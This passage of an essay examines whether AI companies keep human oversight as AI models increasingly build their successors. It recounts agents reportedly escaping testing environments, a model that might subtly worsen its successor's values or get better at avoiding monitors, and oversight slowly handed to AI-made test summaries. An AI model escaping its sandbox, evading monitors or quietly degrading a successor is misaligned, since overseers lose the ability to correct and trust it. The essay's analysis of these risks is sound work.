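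The biggest difference is that premise 6 is false of these companies today. People set the goals, and outsiders have some influence too. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models with their own alignment evaluations. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which, according to the state, the company's agents had escaped their testing environments. Rivals and courts might well notice a problem that a company had overlooked or preferred to ignore. However, a rival can normally test only released models, and unreleased ones may already be helping to build the next generation. Rivals also pressure each other to move fast. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in September for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

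Premise 6 could become true without anyone deciding to remove people. Suppose a manager has to approve each new model. At first she reads the test results herself, then an AI's summary of them, and eventually a summary of tests that AI has designed, run and scored. She still has to approve the model, but everything she knows about it now comes from older models. The companies are somewhere in the middle of this sequence, and AI's share of the work is growing.

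In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic warns that rare misalignment in today's models "could compound as the models build their successors", becoming more frequent but less understood until people lose control. It also thinks the models might be aligned and capable enough to find new solutions, or wise enough to halt development if they can't, and says it is least certain about this part of the future. The warning is close to the argument's conclusion, but it is a forecast by people who build such models, not a measurement.

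### What would not appear in a report

Companies choose what to publish, and even the most open can publish only what they have noticed. They also have reasons to make AI research sound both successful and frightening. A writer in 虎嗅网 complains that AI executives describe AI to investors as a messiah and to Congress as Lucifer. Naam praises OpenAI for publishing detailed data and criticizes Anthropic for withholding evidence from METR's report.

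According to the newsletter Ninzaverse, OpenAI broke one of its own safety rules for months while training at least seven released GPT-5 models, and found out only after somebody built a program to detect the error. The company then published its findings, and three outside organizations reviewed a draft, which counts in favor of its honesty. The rule was clear enough for a program to detect violations, but nobody can write a similar program to detect that a model cares slightly less about people than its predecessor did.

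Such a change would hardly affect the published figures either. An indifferent model could finish as many tasks, merge as much code and speed up research as much as a kind one. Reported incidents might even fall if the model had become better at avoiding the monitors.

OpenAI has a method that could catch some failures its tests miss. Reasoning models read real conversations and look for signs in users' reactions that a model has failed them, even when the users haven't realized it. The method should work best for harm that someone in the conversation can feel. If a model working inside the company gave its successor slightly worse values, the researcher it was helping might notice only that the code ran and the experiment finished early.
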